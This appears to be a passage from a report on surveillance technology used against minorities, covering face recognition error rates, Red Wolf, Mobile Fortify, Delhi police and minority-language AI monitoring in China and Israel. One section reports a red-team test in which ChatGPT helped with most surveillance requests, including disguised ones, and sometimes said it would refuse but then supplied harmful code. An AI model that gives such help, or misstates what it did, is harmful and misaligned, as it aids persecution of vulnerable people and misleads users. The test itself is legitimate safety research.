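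When N × f is small, it is roughly the chance that a person who isn't on a watchlist will match somebody who is, where N is the number of people on the list and f is the software's false match rate. Grother gives the example of a casino with a list of 500 known cheats and software with a false match rate of one in a million. An honest visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of matching somebody on the list, so 10,000 honest visitors a day will set off about five false alarms. If the camera also catches one real cheat that day, about five of the six alarms will be false.

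The table shows what happens with the same software and the same 10,000 honest visitors as the list grows.

| People in the database | Chance that a visitor matches someone | Visitors wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05% | 5 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 6,300 |

An operator with a large database can raise the match threshold to avoid extra false positives, but the program will then miss more true matches. Some programs do not follow the formula that predicts more false positives as the database grows, and their false positives stay roughly constant. A buyer therefore has to test the actual program on whole searches.

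### Whose faces the software confuses

In 2019 NIST found that false positive rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. With good photographs, these rates were highest for East Asian, West African and East African people, and among the lowest for Eastern Europeans. Software has improved a great deal since then, but Grother reports that false match rates still vary between groups for most of the programs developers submit.

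His June 2026 figures for a program that Innovatrics released in 2023 show how wide the gap can be. At a single threshold, the program wrongly matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 pairs of Kenyan women aged 20 or younger, and 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65. Age and sex account for part of that difference, but among men aged 20 to 35, the rate still varied about fifteenfold by country of birth. In a test of whole searches, one program wrongly matched about 1 in 16 East Asian women, compared with about 1 in 1,300 Eastern European men.

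False matches between strangers occur even in excellent photographs. People often blame these errors on cameras that expose dark skin badly, but NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that poor lighting mainly causes the opposite error, in which the program fails to match two pictures of the same person. One possible cause of false matches is that the developers trained the program on too few faces from a group, so it rates different members of that group as too similar.

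The number of wrong matches also depends on who is in the database. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* (2022) shows how to predict a group's false positives from its false match rates and the number of people from each group in the database. In an example of Grother's, a database holds 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 within the smaller group and 1 in 10 million within the larger one, and nobody matches across groups. If police search for 1,000 people from each group who aren't in the database, they get about 200 wrong matches in the smaller group and 8 in the larger. If more arrests then double the smaller group's entries in the database, its wrong matches double to 400, even with the same software.

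Developers can narrow these gaps. Grother notes that some Chinese programs have low false match rates on Chinese faces, and a state with many photographs of a minority could probably train software to tell that minority's members apart. Police would then stop fewer people by mistake and find more of the people they were looking for.

### Red Wolf at the Hebron checkpoints

Hebron is a Palestinian city in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. In H2, the part the Israeli army controls, settlers live among a much larger Palestinian population. Amnesty International's 2023 report *Automated Apartheid* describes Checkpoint 56 in H2, which has two turnstiles and at least 24 cameras on the outside. Palestinians need to pass through it for most of their work, schooling, health care and family visits. They are the only residents who have to use such checkpoints.

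Witnesses told Amnesty International that they first encountered a new face recognition system, Red Wolf, there in 2022. According to Infinity Compliance's *Facial recognition powers ‘automated apartheid’ in Israel*, it scans each person's face and shows soldiers a green, yellow or red signal to guide whether they let the person through, stop them for questioning or arrest them. The Morning Star reports that Red Wolf automatically adds new faces to its records, and that soldiers refuse passage to anyone not already in them.

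That rule makes it a disadvantage to stay off a register. Some Jewish refugees in the Netherlands may have survived because the authorities had no record of them, whereas a Palestinian in H2 cannot get to work without a record. Standing in front of the camera creates that record.

Amnesty International found strong evidence, though not proof, that Red Wolf is connected to two other military systems. Amnesty International UK describes one of them, Wolf Pack, as a vast database of where Palestinians live, who their relatives are and whether the authorities want them for questioning. The other, Blue Wolf, is a phone and tablet app that lets soldiers look people up in that database. Blue Wolf also ranked units by how many Palestinians they had registered, and commanders reportedly gave prizes to the battalions with the highest scores. Former soldiers had described the contest to Breaking the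 Silence, an Israeli veterans' group. Such prizes reward soldiers for photographing anybody, which suits registering a population better than finding suspects.

The army replied that it carries out "necessary security and intelligence operations", according to The Times of Israel's *Israel increasingly using facial recognition to track Palestinians*. An army that fears attacks has reason to look for wanted people at checkpoints, but it can do so without a file on every resident. Amnesty International says that the databases behind Red Wolf contain only Palestinians. The software does not have to infer ethnicity, because the army has already used ethnicity to decide who must be scanned.

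### Mobile Fortify in the United States

In the United States, agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection use a similar tool, a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An agent points the camera at someone's face, and the app searches several government databases and returns personal details, including immigration records. According to Vanderbilt Law School, ICE had previously limited face recognition to ports of entry and investigations of child sexual exploitation.

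Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that the app draws on government databases with more than 1.2 billion face images. That is over three times the US population, so they must include many foreigners and several pictures of some people. With a false match rate of one in a million, a search of all the images would return about 1,200 wrong matches, and even at one in a billion it would return about one. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) can avoid most of these errors by searching only part of the collection or returning only the highest-scoring face. But when the person is not in the database, the highest-scoring face will be someone else's.

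Just Futures Law (2026), an immigrant rights group, cites a report by the news site 404 Media that the app misidentified a woman twice. Even when the app identifies someone correctly, that person's record may be wrong. beSpacific's *How ICE is using facial recognition in Minnesota*, which excerpts a Guardian article, says that federal courts have found some of the databases too inaccurate to support arrest warrants.

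In early 2026 the government sent thousands of agents to Minnesota for a campaign called Operation Metro Surge. The city of Minneapolis estimated that it led to 4,000 arrests. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) reports that agents used Mobile Fortify throughout the campaign, but the city's estimate does not separate out arrests that began with a scan. Agents also photographed citizens who were protesting or watching them work. The technology site Ars Technica reported that one protester told a federal court in Minnesota in a declaration that she lost her place in Global Entry, a fast-track programme for travellers, after an agent scanned her face.

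In an Oregon court case, agents testified that they used a map-based app called Elite to pick areas for their operations, according to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*. They then used Mobile Fortify to help identify people they met there. In one operation, on 30 October 2025, they detained farm workers without warrants, and video shows an agent holding up his phone to a worker's face. A federal judge later said the arrests appeared unlawful and issued a preliminary injunction.

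The published totals do not break down scans by ethnicity. Gurmu and colleagues, who work with Black migrants and their advocates, argue that the scans burden Black people most, partly because police already watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, but they give no count to establish this. Their concern about errors has better support, since NIST has found that many programs have high false positive rates for East Africans, and Minnesota has the country's largest Somali community. The risk there depends on which program the app uses and how strict its threshold is.

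There is more evidence about whom agents stop. Los Angeles residents are suing over patrols in which agents allegedly stopped people because of their location, type of work, language or accent, and race or ethnicity. In September 2025 the Supreme Court suspended a lower court's limits on these stops while the case continued. In February 2026 a federal judge let most of the lawsuit go ahead and called the government's account of the Supreme Court's decision "false", according to Mealey's *Judge* (2026). If agents select people by ethnicity and then scan them, they will scan some ethnic groups more than others, even if the software works equally well on every face.

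DHS told The Washington Post that Mobile Fortify has "formal privacy oversight" and "strict limits" on how staff can access, use and keep the data. But according to an internal document obtained by 404 Media, people cannot refuse a scan, and the government keeps the results for 15 years, even for citizens. In November 2025 a coalition led by EPIC (2025), an American privacy organisation, asked the department's chief privacy officer to stop ICE from using the app.

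The government's best legal argument is probably that people show their faces in public, so an agent needs no warrant to photograph them. Immigration agents may also question people, and may briefly hold someone they reasonably suspect of being in the country illegally. This reasoning supports photographing people better than it supports stopping them, because a later face match cannot justify a stop that an agent had no good reason to make. Minnesota also disputes in its lawsuit how voluntary these meetings are, describing masked agents who demand proof of citizenship in supposedly "consensual" encounters, according to Biometric Update.

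Minnesota sued the federal government in January 2026, and Illinois and Chicago jointly filed their own suit that month. Illinois and Chicago say in their complaint that agents had used Mobile Fortify in the field more than 100,000 times. If only 1 percent of those scans returned the wrong person, that would be more than 1,000 mistakes. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Investigating ICE’s Use of Mobile Fortify* describes another lawsuit seeking the government's records on the app, which might show the error rate and who was scanned. The government also released a version for state and local police in November 2025. Just Futures Law found that this version had since disappeared from Google's app store, and could not tell whether any police department was using it.

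### Delhi's 80 percent

Delhi's police acquired face recognition after a court case about missing children. By 2020 they had confirmed that they were also using it for criminal investigations, according to The Hindu's *Delhi Police’s use of facial recognition technology*. In 2022 they told the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, that they treat a similarity score above 80 percent as a positive match.

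Face recognition programs score how alike two faces are on scales their developers choose, so an 80 percent score does not mean an 80 percent chance that two pictures show the same person. Biometric Update's *Indian police using 80 percent facial recognition confidence threshold* notes that an Indian newspaper mistook the threshold for an accuracy rate. When Grother compared two pictures of John Lennon, one program gave a strong match a score of 6,803.72 and another gave it 0.4118. To judge Delhi's threshold, an outsider would need to know how often pictures of different people score above 80 percent with the same program and the same kind of footage. People who score below the threshold can remain under investigation, Outlook India reports.

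The police made their best-known use of the system after riots in north-east Delhi in February 2020, which followed months of protest against the Citizenship Amendment Act. The riots killed 53 people, 40 of them Muslim. On 12 March Amit Shah, the home minister, told parliament that face recognition had identified nearly 2,000 people as instigators. Security Today's *Security technology comes to police help* quotes the police commissioner as saying a year later that technology had led to only 231 of 1,818 arrests, 137 of them through face matches with criminal records and the rest through driving licence photographs and other information. The Hindu reported from the same press conference that face recognition on licence photographs had led to 94 arrests. Depending on which of these arrests are counted, face recognition accounted for between 5 and 13 percent of the total.

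Police had good reason to search footage of a deadly riot for the people responsible, but there was a danger that they would search for only one side. The Caravan recounts reports that police failed to register complaints by Muslims accusing BJP members of leading the violence, and that they charged Muslim men even when the victims were Muslim. The commissioner called the investigation "free and fair" and said his force had acknowledged every complaint. The arrest figures do not include religion, so they cannot show whether the investigation was one-sided. Even error-free software would produce one-sided results if investigators gave it only pictures of Muslim suspects.

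Police later used the system after violence at a farmers' protest in 2021 and after clashes in Jahangirpuri, another part of Delhi, in 2022. By July 2026 they were running live face searches on crowds. The OECD's *Delhi Police Use Facial Recognition to Identify Over 2,500 at Jantar Mantar* (2026) describes cameras at the city's main protest site that flagged more than 2,500 people as having criminal records. Nobody can tell how many of these matches were wrong without knowing the size of the crowd, the size of the database and the false match rate. Protesters with a record may also stay away from future protests, even if they are not suspected of anything. The European Union restricts live searches of this kind.

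### What tracking adds to a register

A population register shows where someone lived when an official last updated it, so it was little help in finding Jews who had gone into hiding in Nazi-occupied Amsterdam. Cameras connected to a face search can find a person who has moved without telling the authorities, if that person goes outside. After a few weeks, the sightings can also show where the person sleeps and works, and whom they meet.

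Police can use cameras to create a register of a group even if its members have never been recorded as belonging to it. They could put a camera across the street from the temple of the invented Merrin, instead of raiding it, and compare everyone who entered with the photographs on identity cards. Regular visits would distinguish worshippers from a plumber who came once, but someone who closely resembled a worshipper might still be wrongly matched every week.

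Face search also makes checkpoints selective. Guards at Rwandan roadblocks had to stop people and read their cards. With face search, soldiers can let most people through and hold only the few whose records are flagged, as police in Xinjiang do. This takes fewer guards and disrupts trade less, so a state can keep the checkpoint running for years. A forged card is also less useful, because soldiers can search for the face instead. But they see only what somebody entered in the record, so a helpful clerk could protect people by changing the database as well as the card.

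### Where face search fails

Grother says a face search should always succeed if the police use a leading recent program, the person is in the database, the stored picture is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image and its quality is reasonable. He lists exceptions to this, including twins and covered faces.

Turning away from the camera protects people less than it used to. Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself in a database with 12 million other people. In his 2026 tests, leading programs ranked it first both when he searched with a photo taken in shadow and when he used one with his head turned 90 degrees. Programs from about 2023 could already find him when he wore sunglasses. A mask covers more of the face and can still prevent a match, but a soldier at a turnstile can order someone to take it off.

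Poor images do not reliably protect people. When a face is only a few dozen pixels wide, the program may miss the right person, but it may also give the wrong person a high score. Old stored pictures protect people better, particularly young people. In tests of a 2024 program from Clearview AI, searches missed 15.5 percent of women and 22.3 percent of men whose stored pictures had been taken ten years earlier, in their early teens.

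A face search cannot identify someone whose picture is not in the database, but the lack of a record can itself cause trouble. In Hebron, people without a record are turned back, and in Xinjiang, police treated gaps in tracking as suspicious. When Mobile Fortify finds no match, the person may have crossed the border unseen, or may be a citizen who has never applied for a passport. An agent already suspicious of someone's accent could take the missing record as confirmation.

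## Using language models to monitor what minorities say and write

Cameras and face search can show whom a person meets, but not what they talk about. Xinjiang's police data often didn't show this either. When the IJOP flagged Ms. T, the woman in Aksu, over four phone calls, the stated reason was where the calls came from, not what anyone said. A state used to need trained listeners to learn what people say in a language that few officials speak. Language models can now do part of that work, though less well in languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan.

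### The need for listeners

A security agency that recorded 20,000 hours of phone calls a day in a minority language would need 2,500 people, each listening for eight hours a day, to hear everything once. They would have to understand slang, jokes and speech over poor connections. Most people who can do that belong to the minority, and a state that persecutes the group may not trust them. A listener can leave something out of a report to protect a neighbour, much as a clerk in Rwanda protected a friend by writing "Hutu" on the friend's identity card.

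An agency with few listeners can listen to only a few people, usually ones it already suspects. Written messages are easier to monitor because a computer can search them for keywords, but a search for "prayer" will find an exam joke that contains the word and miss a prayer meeting that everyone calls "tea".

Chinese internet companies still hire people to review content that software cannot assess. In *The party's AI*, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for online censors and found that employers wanted people who knew minority languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra, published the study, and the Human Rights Foundation, an American advocacy group, funded it.

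### What a language model changes

A large language model is a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage. In the process it also becomes able to translate, classify and summarise. Together with speech recognition, it can take on five jobs:

1. Transcription. A speech recognition program turns recordings into text that a computer can search.
2. Translation. The model puts the text into a language that officials read.
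3. Sorting. An official describes a category in a sentence, such as complaints about the closure of a mosque, and the model picks out messages that seem to fit, whatever words they use. Older classifiers usually needed many labelled examples.
4. Summary. The model condenses a year of someone's calls into a page.
5. Answering questions. An officer types a question, a search program finds the stored passages closest to it in meaning, and the model writes an answer from them.

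Language models probably change monitoring most by answering questions about stored calls, because this makes old recordings useful. Suppose a mother tells her sister that the children go to Uncle Karim on Thursdays. No keyword list would catch that. But if Karim mentioned in another call that he teaches children the Quran, an officer could ask a model about illegal religious lessons and it could connect the two calls, even if nobody suspected the family when the agency recorded them. The model could also wrongly flag a family whose Uncle Karim teaches maths.

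### Why small languages are harder

Language models work best in languages with a lot of training text, such as English and Mandarin. In a language with little text, many words appear only a few times in the training data. Uyghur adds a further difficulty because its speakers build long words by adding endings to a root, so one root can appear in hundreds of forms, most of them rare. Much of the text that does exist is news and official documents, which are written very differently from personal messages.

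Text from abroad is less useful to developers than one might expect from the number of speakers there, because it may be in a different script. According to Ryan and colleagues, 13 million people speak Kazakh in Kazakhstan, compared with almost 2 million in China. But Kazakhs in China write with Arabic letters, while those in Kazakhstan mostly use Cyrillic. Similarly, Mongolian is written in the traditional vertical script in Inner Mongolia and in Cyrillic in independent Mongolia. Developers can convert one script into another, but this can introduce errors, as it did with the voter rolls in West Bengal.

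Errors also build up from one step to the next. If software transcribes, translates and sorts messages, and each step is correct 90 percent of the time with unrelated errors, it gets all three steps right for 73 percent of messages. If each step is correct 70 percent of the time, it gets all three right for only 34 percent.

A bad translation can be worse than none, because a language model produces fluent text even when the translation is unreliable. An officer who reads only Mandarin sees a clear sentence and cannot tell that the Uyghur original meant something else. A similar error by older translation software led to an arrest in 2017, when Israeli police held a Palestinian builder for several hours because Facebook had translated the "good morning" on his photograph as "attack them". Arabic has many speakers, but its spoken dialects differ greatly from the standard form used in most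 Arabic books and newspapers.

### Minority-language models in China

China has about 12 million Uyghurs, 6 million Tibetans, 6 million Mongolians and 1.7 million Koreans, together less than 2 percent of the population. Ryan and colleagues found that DeepSeek and other commercial Chinese models handle these groups' languages poorly, and argue that companies have little reason to fix this for so few customers. This explanation is weak for Korean, since South Korea produces huge amounts of text that any developer can train models on, but it is more convincing for the other three languages.

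The Chinese government is funding a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing, which the Ministry of Education set up in 2023 to build language models in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean and use them to analyse public opinion among minorities. The laboratory says on its website that people with "ulterior motives" spread false information online to undermine ethnic unity. It ultimately wants a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would follow topics and moods in text, pictures and video and warn officials early. Six regional universities share language data with it. A second centre at Minzu has received state money for related projects, including one to detect and track topics that people discuss online in both Tibetan and Chinese.

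An announced project may never work, or it may work but do something harmless. The table groups the main examples in the institute's study by how far they had progressed.

| Project | What the evidence shows | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion-control platform at Minzu University | A state laboratory describes it as a research goal | Planned |
| Tibetan language models in Lhasa | City authorities announced a project in June 2025, partly for "long-term stability" | Planned |
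| Tibetan model at China Mobile | The Tibet branch sought a contractor in September 2025 to move it to Huawei servers | Out to tender |
| Speech and translation software for seven minority languages | A state translation bureau developed it in 2019 and 2020 | Developed, for translation |
| Public service platform in Khorgos, a border city | DeepSeek launched it in 2025, with answers in Uyghur and Kazakh among other languages | Launched, for public services |
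| Human reviewers who read Uyghur or Tibetan | Companies advertised for them | Recruiting |

None of these examples shows police using a language model to read minority-language messages. The study says the government is "in some cases already testing" such analysis, but most of its evidence concerns funding and stated aims. Its closest link to actual repression is older software for analysing opinion and minority languages, which Kevin Zhang of the Beijing Institute of Technology developed to support the crackdown in Xinjiang. He now works on similar systems for use abroad.

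In a March 2026 CIVICUS interview, *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting*, Fergus Ryan said that the platforms scan text, audio and video in Tibetan and Uyghur for cultural advocacy, dissent or religious activity. However, the study he led describes Minzu's platform as something the laboratory will eventually build. Ryan may have learned more in the months between the study and the interview, but the written evidence supports the study's more cautious account.

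The Khorgos platform shows that a commercial developer can make a model useful in Uyghur for some purposes. But a censor has to judge whether a poem is about a lost lover or a lost homeland, which is much harder than handling routine questions at a government counter. Ryan told CIVICUS that activists in China use euphemisms and satire to get past automated filters, and that companies employ thousands of people to spot new examples and feed them into the software. Speakers of a small language may stay ahead of the filters for longer, because fewer reviewers can read it.

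Minzu's laboratory also wants to monitor people outside China. It says its research covers both minority regions and the countries of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of foreign investment and infrastructure. More than a million Uyghur speakers live in Central Asia and Turkey, and there are Tibetan communities in India and Nepal. A 2022 white paper by the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence said that language barriers in these countries hinder counter-terrorism, "maintaining stability" and the analysis of public opinion.

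### The Ethnic Unity Law

Demand for such monitoring is likely to grow under the Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress, which took effect in China on 1 July 2026. The law makes Mandarin the basic language of teaching and forbids parents from teaching children ideas harmful to ethnic unity. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's New Ethnic Unity Law* contrasts it with a 1984 law that provided for education in minority languages and warned against Han chauvinism. If the policy succeeds, more young Uyghurs and Tibetans will write to each other in Mandarin, which existing software processes well.

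Article 31 bans content that undermines ethnic unity, including ethnic hatred and discrimination. A website operator who finds such content must stop transmitting it, delete it, keep a record and report it to the authorities. *Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress* (Wei, 2026) compares drafts of the law and shows that lawmakers tightened this duty. The first draft told operators only to "take measures" at once, without mentioning deletion. Under Article 61, the authorities can punish operators who fail in this duty and refuse to correct the failure. An operator with no Kazakh-speaking staff may therefore find it safest to delete any doubtful post in Kazakh.

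Article 52 of the Ethnic Unity Law requires officials to strengthen the "investigation, identification, assessment, early warning and disposition of major risks" in ethnic affairs, according to the translation quoted in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026). Lopez and Ottinger argue that only AI could realistically supply enough labour to enforce so broad a law. Local governments may use AI for this, but Article 52 does not require them to read everyone's messages. They could also send officials to people's homes, as they did in Xinjiang, or rely on informers, since Article 54 gives citizens a right to report one another. The law mentions AI only in Article 31, as a way to promote exchange between ethnic groups.

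The Chinese government says the law is meant to build a sense of "national community" (Wei, 2026, *Why China's ethnic unity law marks a shift towards assimilation*) and is consistent with international practice (CIVICUS, 2026, *The Ethnic Unity Law Means There Is One Acceptable Way*). The law prohibits discrimination against any ethnic group, and many democracies ban incitement to ethnic hatred. But "undermining ethnic unity" is a much looser offence than incitement, and a complaint about a school that has stopped teaching in Tibetan could fall under it. Eight UN human rights experts wrote to Beijing in April 2026 about the law's possible effect on rights, though Lopez and Ottinger note that the experts raised no concerns about AI.

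China had already banned online content that incites ethnic hatred since 2017 and had required platforms to police content that undermines ethnic unity since March 2020. Under the new law, it also claims power over people outside the country, whatever their citizenship. Hood reports in *Fears Mount In Kazakhstan As Beijing's 'Ethnic Unity Law' Looms* that Chinese-born members of mostly Muslim Turkic minorities in Kazakhstan feel pressured. Such a threat can silence people before China can read what they write, because they cannot know which messages it reads.

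### Hate speech in Kazakh and Mongolian

Lopez and Ottinger tested how well current models could enforce the law. They found that the commercial models would still write hate speech when asked in minority languages such as Kazakh and Mongolian. They concluded that AI cannot yet fully meet the law's demands, and that the state's progress with minority languages is not reaching the models the public uses.

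The result reflects a failure of the models' training to refuse, not an inability to use these languages, since a model that can write an insult in Kazakh must have learned some Kazakh. Developers do this training mostly in widely used languages, and it often carries over badly to others. A model that does not detect hate speech in a request may also miss it in a post, so the test is a reason to doubt that the same models would censor posts well. But the test is not conclusive, because platforms usually moderate posts with separate classifiers, and a state laboratory can train one specifically on Kazakh posts that human reviewers have labelled.

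Weak moderation can both help and harm minorities. It lets a Kazakh speaker criticise the government, but it also lets someone else spread hatred in Kazakh against a smaller group.

Models can serve the law in ways other than detection. Lopez and Ottinger point out that AI also produces material the state wants people to see and intelligence on people it wants to watch. As an example of such material, Ryan told CIVICUS that his team showed a model from Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, a photograph of a protest against human rights violations in Xinjiang. The model described people holding signs with "incorrect statements" based on "prejudice and lies".

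### An Israeli model trained on intercepted calls

A state that intercepts a whole population's calls has the examples of everyday speech that commercial developers lack. In March 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli army intelligence unit that specialises in cyber warfare and surveillance, was training a language model on millions of Arabic conversations obtained by monitoring Palestinians in the occupied territories. The magazine investigated the project with Local Call and the Guardian.

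The model was to learn the spoken Arabic of Palestinians and Lebanese dialects, according to The Jerusalem Post. The unit wanted a chatbot that could answer questions about the people the unit monitors. The Guardian's *Israeli military reservists using expertise gained at Google, Meta and Microsoft* (2025) describes how reservists brought skills from those companies to the project.

The evidence that this project existed is stronger than the evidence for many claims about secret military software. A former military intelligence technologist partly revealed it in a public talk and said he oversaw it, according to *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data*, a Guardian report carried by the Irish Examiner. It is less clear whether the model worked. It was still in development in March 2025, and the reports do not link any arrest or air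 strike to an answer it gave.

Training a language model on Palestinians' phone calls would mainly teach it how Palestinians talk. To answer a question about one man reliably, it would also need to look up his own conversations. Without them, it might still give a plausible answer, because language models can invent details about real people. An invented answer about whether he supported an armed group could be deadly, and an officer who knows no Arabic would have trouble checking it.

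Israel has an obvious reason to listen to people planning attacks, but a language model needs a lot of ordinary conversation to learn a dialect, so the unit had to use the calls of people it did not suspect of anything. Those people did not choose to help build a tool for monitoring them, and their calls made it better at understanding their neighbours.

### The calls in Microsoft's cloud

Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population*, which excerpts an investigation by the Guardian and its partners, reports that Unit 8200 stored Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Israel had long intercepted calls in the occupied territories because it controls the telecommunications infrastructure there. The new system let officers play back the calls of many more ordinary civilians. Leaked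 Microsoft files suggested that much of the unit's sensitive data might be in the Netherlands and Ireland.

Three sources from Unit 8200 said that the archive had helped officers prepare deadly air strikes and had shaped operations in Gaza and the West Bank. The archive is dangerous even without a language model, because officers who have a suspect's name can listen to that person's old calls. A model would let them search the archive by asking a question, without first having a name.

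Microsoft had already commissioned an external review of its work with the Israeli military, after reports in January 2025 about the army's reliance on its technology during the war in Gaza. In May the company said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud or AI products to target or harm people there. After the reports about the phone calls, it ordered a second review. In September it said it had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting and had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

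The second review reached a different result, even though Microsoft said it had not looked at the customer's content. The review relied on Microsoft's business records, such as how much storage the ministry used and where. A cloud company can therefore learn enough to act without reading what a customer stores, at least once journalists have told it what to look for. But cutting off a customer does not destroy recordings the customer has copied elsewhere.

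### What users ask commercial chatbots to do

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, publishes reports on accounts it has banned for misuse. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) summarises a February 2025 report on accounts that OpenAI traced to China. Their users asked ChatGPT to debug a tool meant to find human rights demonstrations on social media and report them to the Chinese authorities. They also had it write sales material and analyse screenshots of announcements for Uyghur rights protests.

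In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned the account of a user probably connected with a Chinese government body. The user had asked for help writing a proposal for a tool to analyse the travel and police records of Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people.

The account holders mostly asked for help with routine tasks that supported surveillance, such as debugging, translation and writing sales pitches. Such misuse is hard to spot because a request to fix a few lines of code looks much the same whatever the code is for. OpenAI could see what users typed but not whether any of the tools worked, and its reports cannot cover users it failed to notice.

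Hussain tested how often ChatGPT would decline to help with surveillance by submitting 110 requests to its public website between March and May 2026, each in a new session without logging in. The requests covered seven areas, from planning camera networks to inferring private facts such as immigration status. Half were worded plainly, and the rest were disguised in ways known to get around safeguards. A human reviewer read every answer and judged whether it gave substantial help.

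ChatGPT helped with 33 of the 55 plain requests (60 percent) and 40 of the 55 disguised ones (73 percent). It helped most often with requests that combined several kinds of surveillance (11 of 12) and least often with those involving disinformation and censorship (8 of 18). It also helped with 12 of 15 requests about planning physical surveillance. For 35 of the 40 disguised requests it helped with, it gave no legal or ethical warning and did not suggest a less intrusive alternative. In a few answers, it said it would not help but then supplied harmful code.

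These percentages apply only to the 110 requests, which Hussain developed partly by trying them on ChatGPT and does not present as a representative sample. The plain and disguised requests were for different things, so the gap between 60 and 73 percent does not measure how much the disguises helped. Some requests have lawful uses, such as recognising faces across several cameras. Still, plain wording was enough most of the time, which a developer that wanted to prevent this kind of help would have trouble explaining.

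Stricter refusals would mainly hinder groups without engineers, such as a local police office or a vigilante group. They would also turn away some people who study surveillance to resist it. Refusals and bans only work reliably while a user depends on the company's servers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where the developer never sees the requests. Unit 8200 and the laboratory at Minzu University set out to train their own models.

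## How much the technology adds to a state's power to persecute

Persecution takes a lot of labour, because people have to be watched, questioned, stopped in the street and guarded in prison, and their files have to be read. A state that hands part of this work to software might be able to persecute more people with the same staff. It is hard to tell whether any state has gained power this way, because the governments that buy the most surveillance software tend to be the ones that most want to control people.

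### Fewer watchers, informers and refusals

Suppose a state wants to watch all 40,000 members of a minority it persecutes. If one officer can keep track of 20 people by following them and talking to their neighbours, the state needs 2,000 officers. If cameras and phone records track people's movements instead, and software reports only changes in someone's routine, one officer might manage 500 people, and 80 officers would be enough. Sania and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, say that AI dramatically reduces the cost and labour of mass surveillance.

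Software may also make informers less necessary. Killers in Rwanda could check a doubtful identity card by asking people in the holder's home region, but only if someone there was willing to talk. A camera outside a prayer house can record who attends without the neighbours' help. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, suggests that dictators may adopt digital surveillance partly to control religious or ethnic groups that are hard to penetrate.

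A small staff also contains fewer people who might refuse. If each officer had a 1 percent chance of warning the people he watched, about 20 of the 2,000 officers would do so, but probably no more than one or two of the 80. But each of the 80 would have access to far more data, so one disloyal officer could do the persecutors more damage. The anonymous source in Xinjiang who leaked the Aksu spreadsheet exposed more than 2,000 detentions at once.

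The added power looks clearest in control over people's movement. Human Rights Watch compares Xinjiang's checkpoints with the system under Mao Zedong, when police could detain anyone who left the district where they were registered. Most of those controls became obsolete after 1979 because a market economy needs workers who can travel. Checkpoints that stop only flagged people let the state restrict their movement while others can still travel for work.

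### Political will

Persecutors committed genocide without AI in Nazi-occupied eastern Europe and in Rwanda. In both places, the victims were easy to find or had neighbours who would identify them. That is not true of every minority, so AI might still add to a state's power to persecute elsewhere.

A comparison of regions within China is better evidence that political will matters. Police throughout the country have bought face recognition, but only the authorities in Xinjiang put up to a million people in camps. Leibold, in *The Spectre of Insecurity*, attributes the camps to party leaders' irrational fears of instability and of the country breaking apart, and to their conviction that accommodating minorities had failed. Software may have fed those fears by producing long lists of suspects, but the leaders were already afraid before the IJOP existed. Drawing on field research in Thailand,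 the Philippines and Ethiopia, Feldstein (2021) also argues in *The Rise of Digital Repression* that a government's digital strategy depends on its leaders, how repressive it already is and how capable the state is, as well as on the technology.

In an interview with Cheung (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that Chinese surveillance depends less on face recognition and GPS tracking than on the Communist Party's huge network of people. He describes this surveillance as "preventive repression", which means stopping opposition before it becomes a protest, because crackdowns like the one in 1989 damage a regime much more.

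Will and capacity both help explain persecution, because a government must want it enough to accept the expense and disruption, and software can reduce both. This probably makes little difference to rulers who would persecute a group regardless. It matters more to rulers who want to but cannot spare the staff, or who fear the economic damage from closing roads and emptying workplaces.

### Face recognition and protest in China

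In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues measured whether face recognition helps Chinese officials prevent unrest. They collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020, and searched about 3 million government contracts for purchases from face recognition companies. They found that police bought more face recognition software after unrest increased. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much places and periods differ), police purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

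Police buy face recognition software where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison between cities could make it look as if the software caused protests. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, which police cannot control and which affects how likely people are to protest, especially when there is unrest elsewhere in the country. They tested whether weather that favors protest led to less unrest in places that had already bought more police AI than in places that had bought less. The table shows how the weather's effect on unrest changed when a place had one standard deviation more of each kind of equipment.

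| Earlier purchases | Change in the unrest that favourable weather produced |
|---|---|
| Face recognition for police | Down by a quarter |
| Face recognition and cameras for police | Down by at least half |
| Cameras for police, without face recognition | No clear reduction |
| Face recognition for other agencies, such as hospitals | No clear reduction |

If favourable weather would normally bring eight extra incidents to a prefecture, it would bring about six to a prefecture with more face recognition. Other agencies' purchases showed no such effect, which makes it less likely that places with a lot of AI simply had better governments. But the estimate for police is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval running from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half.

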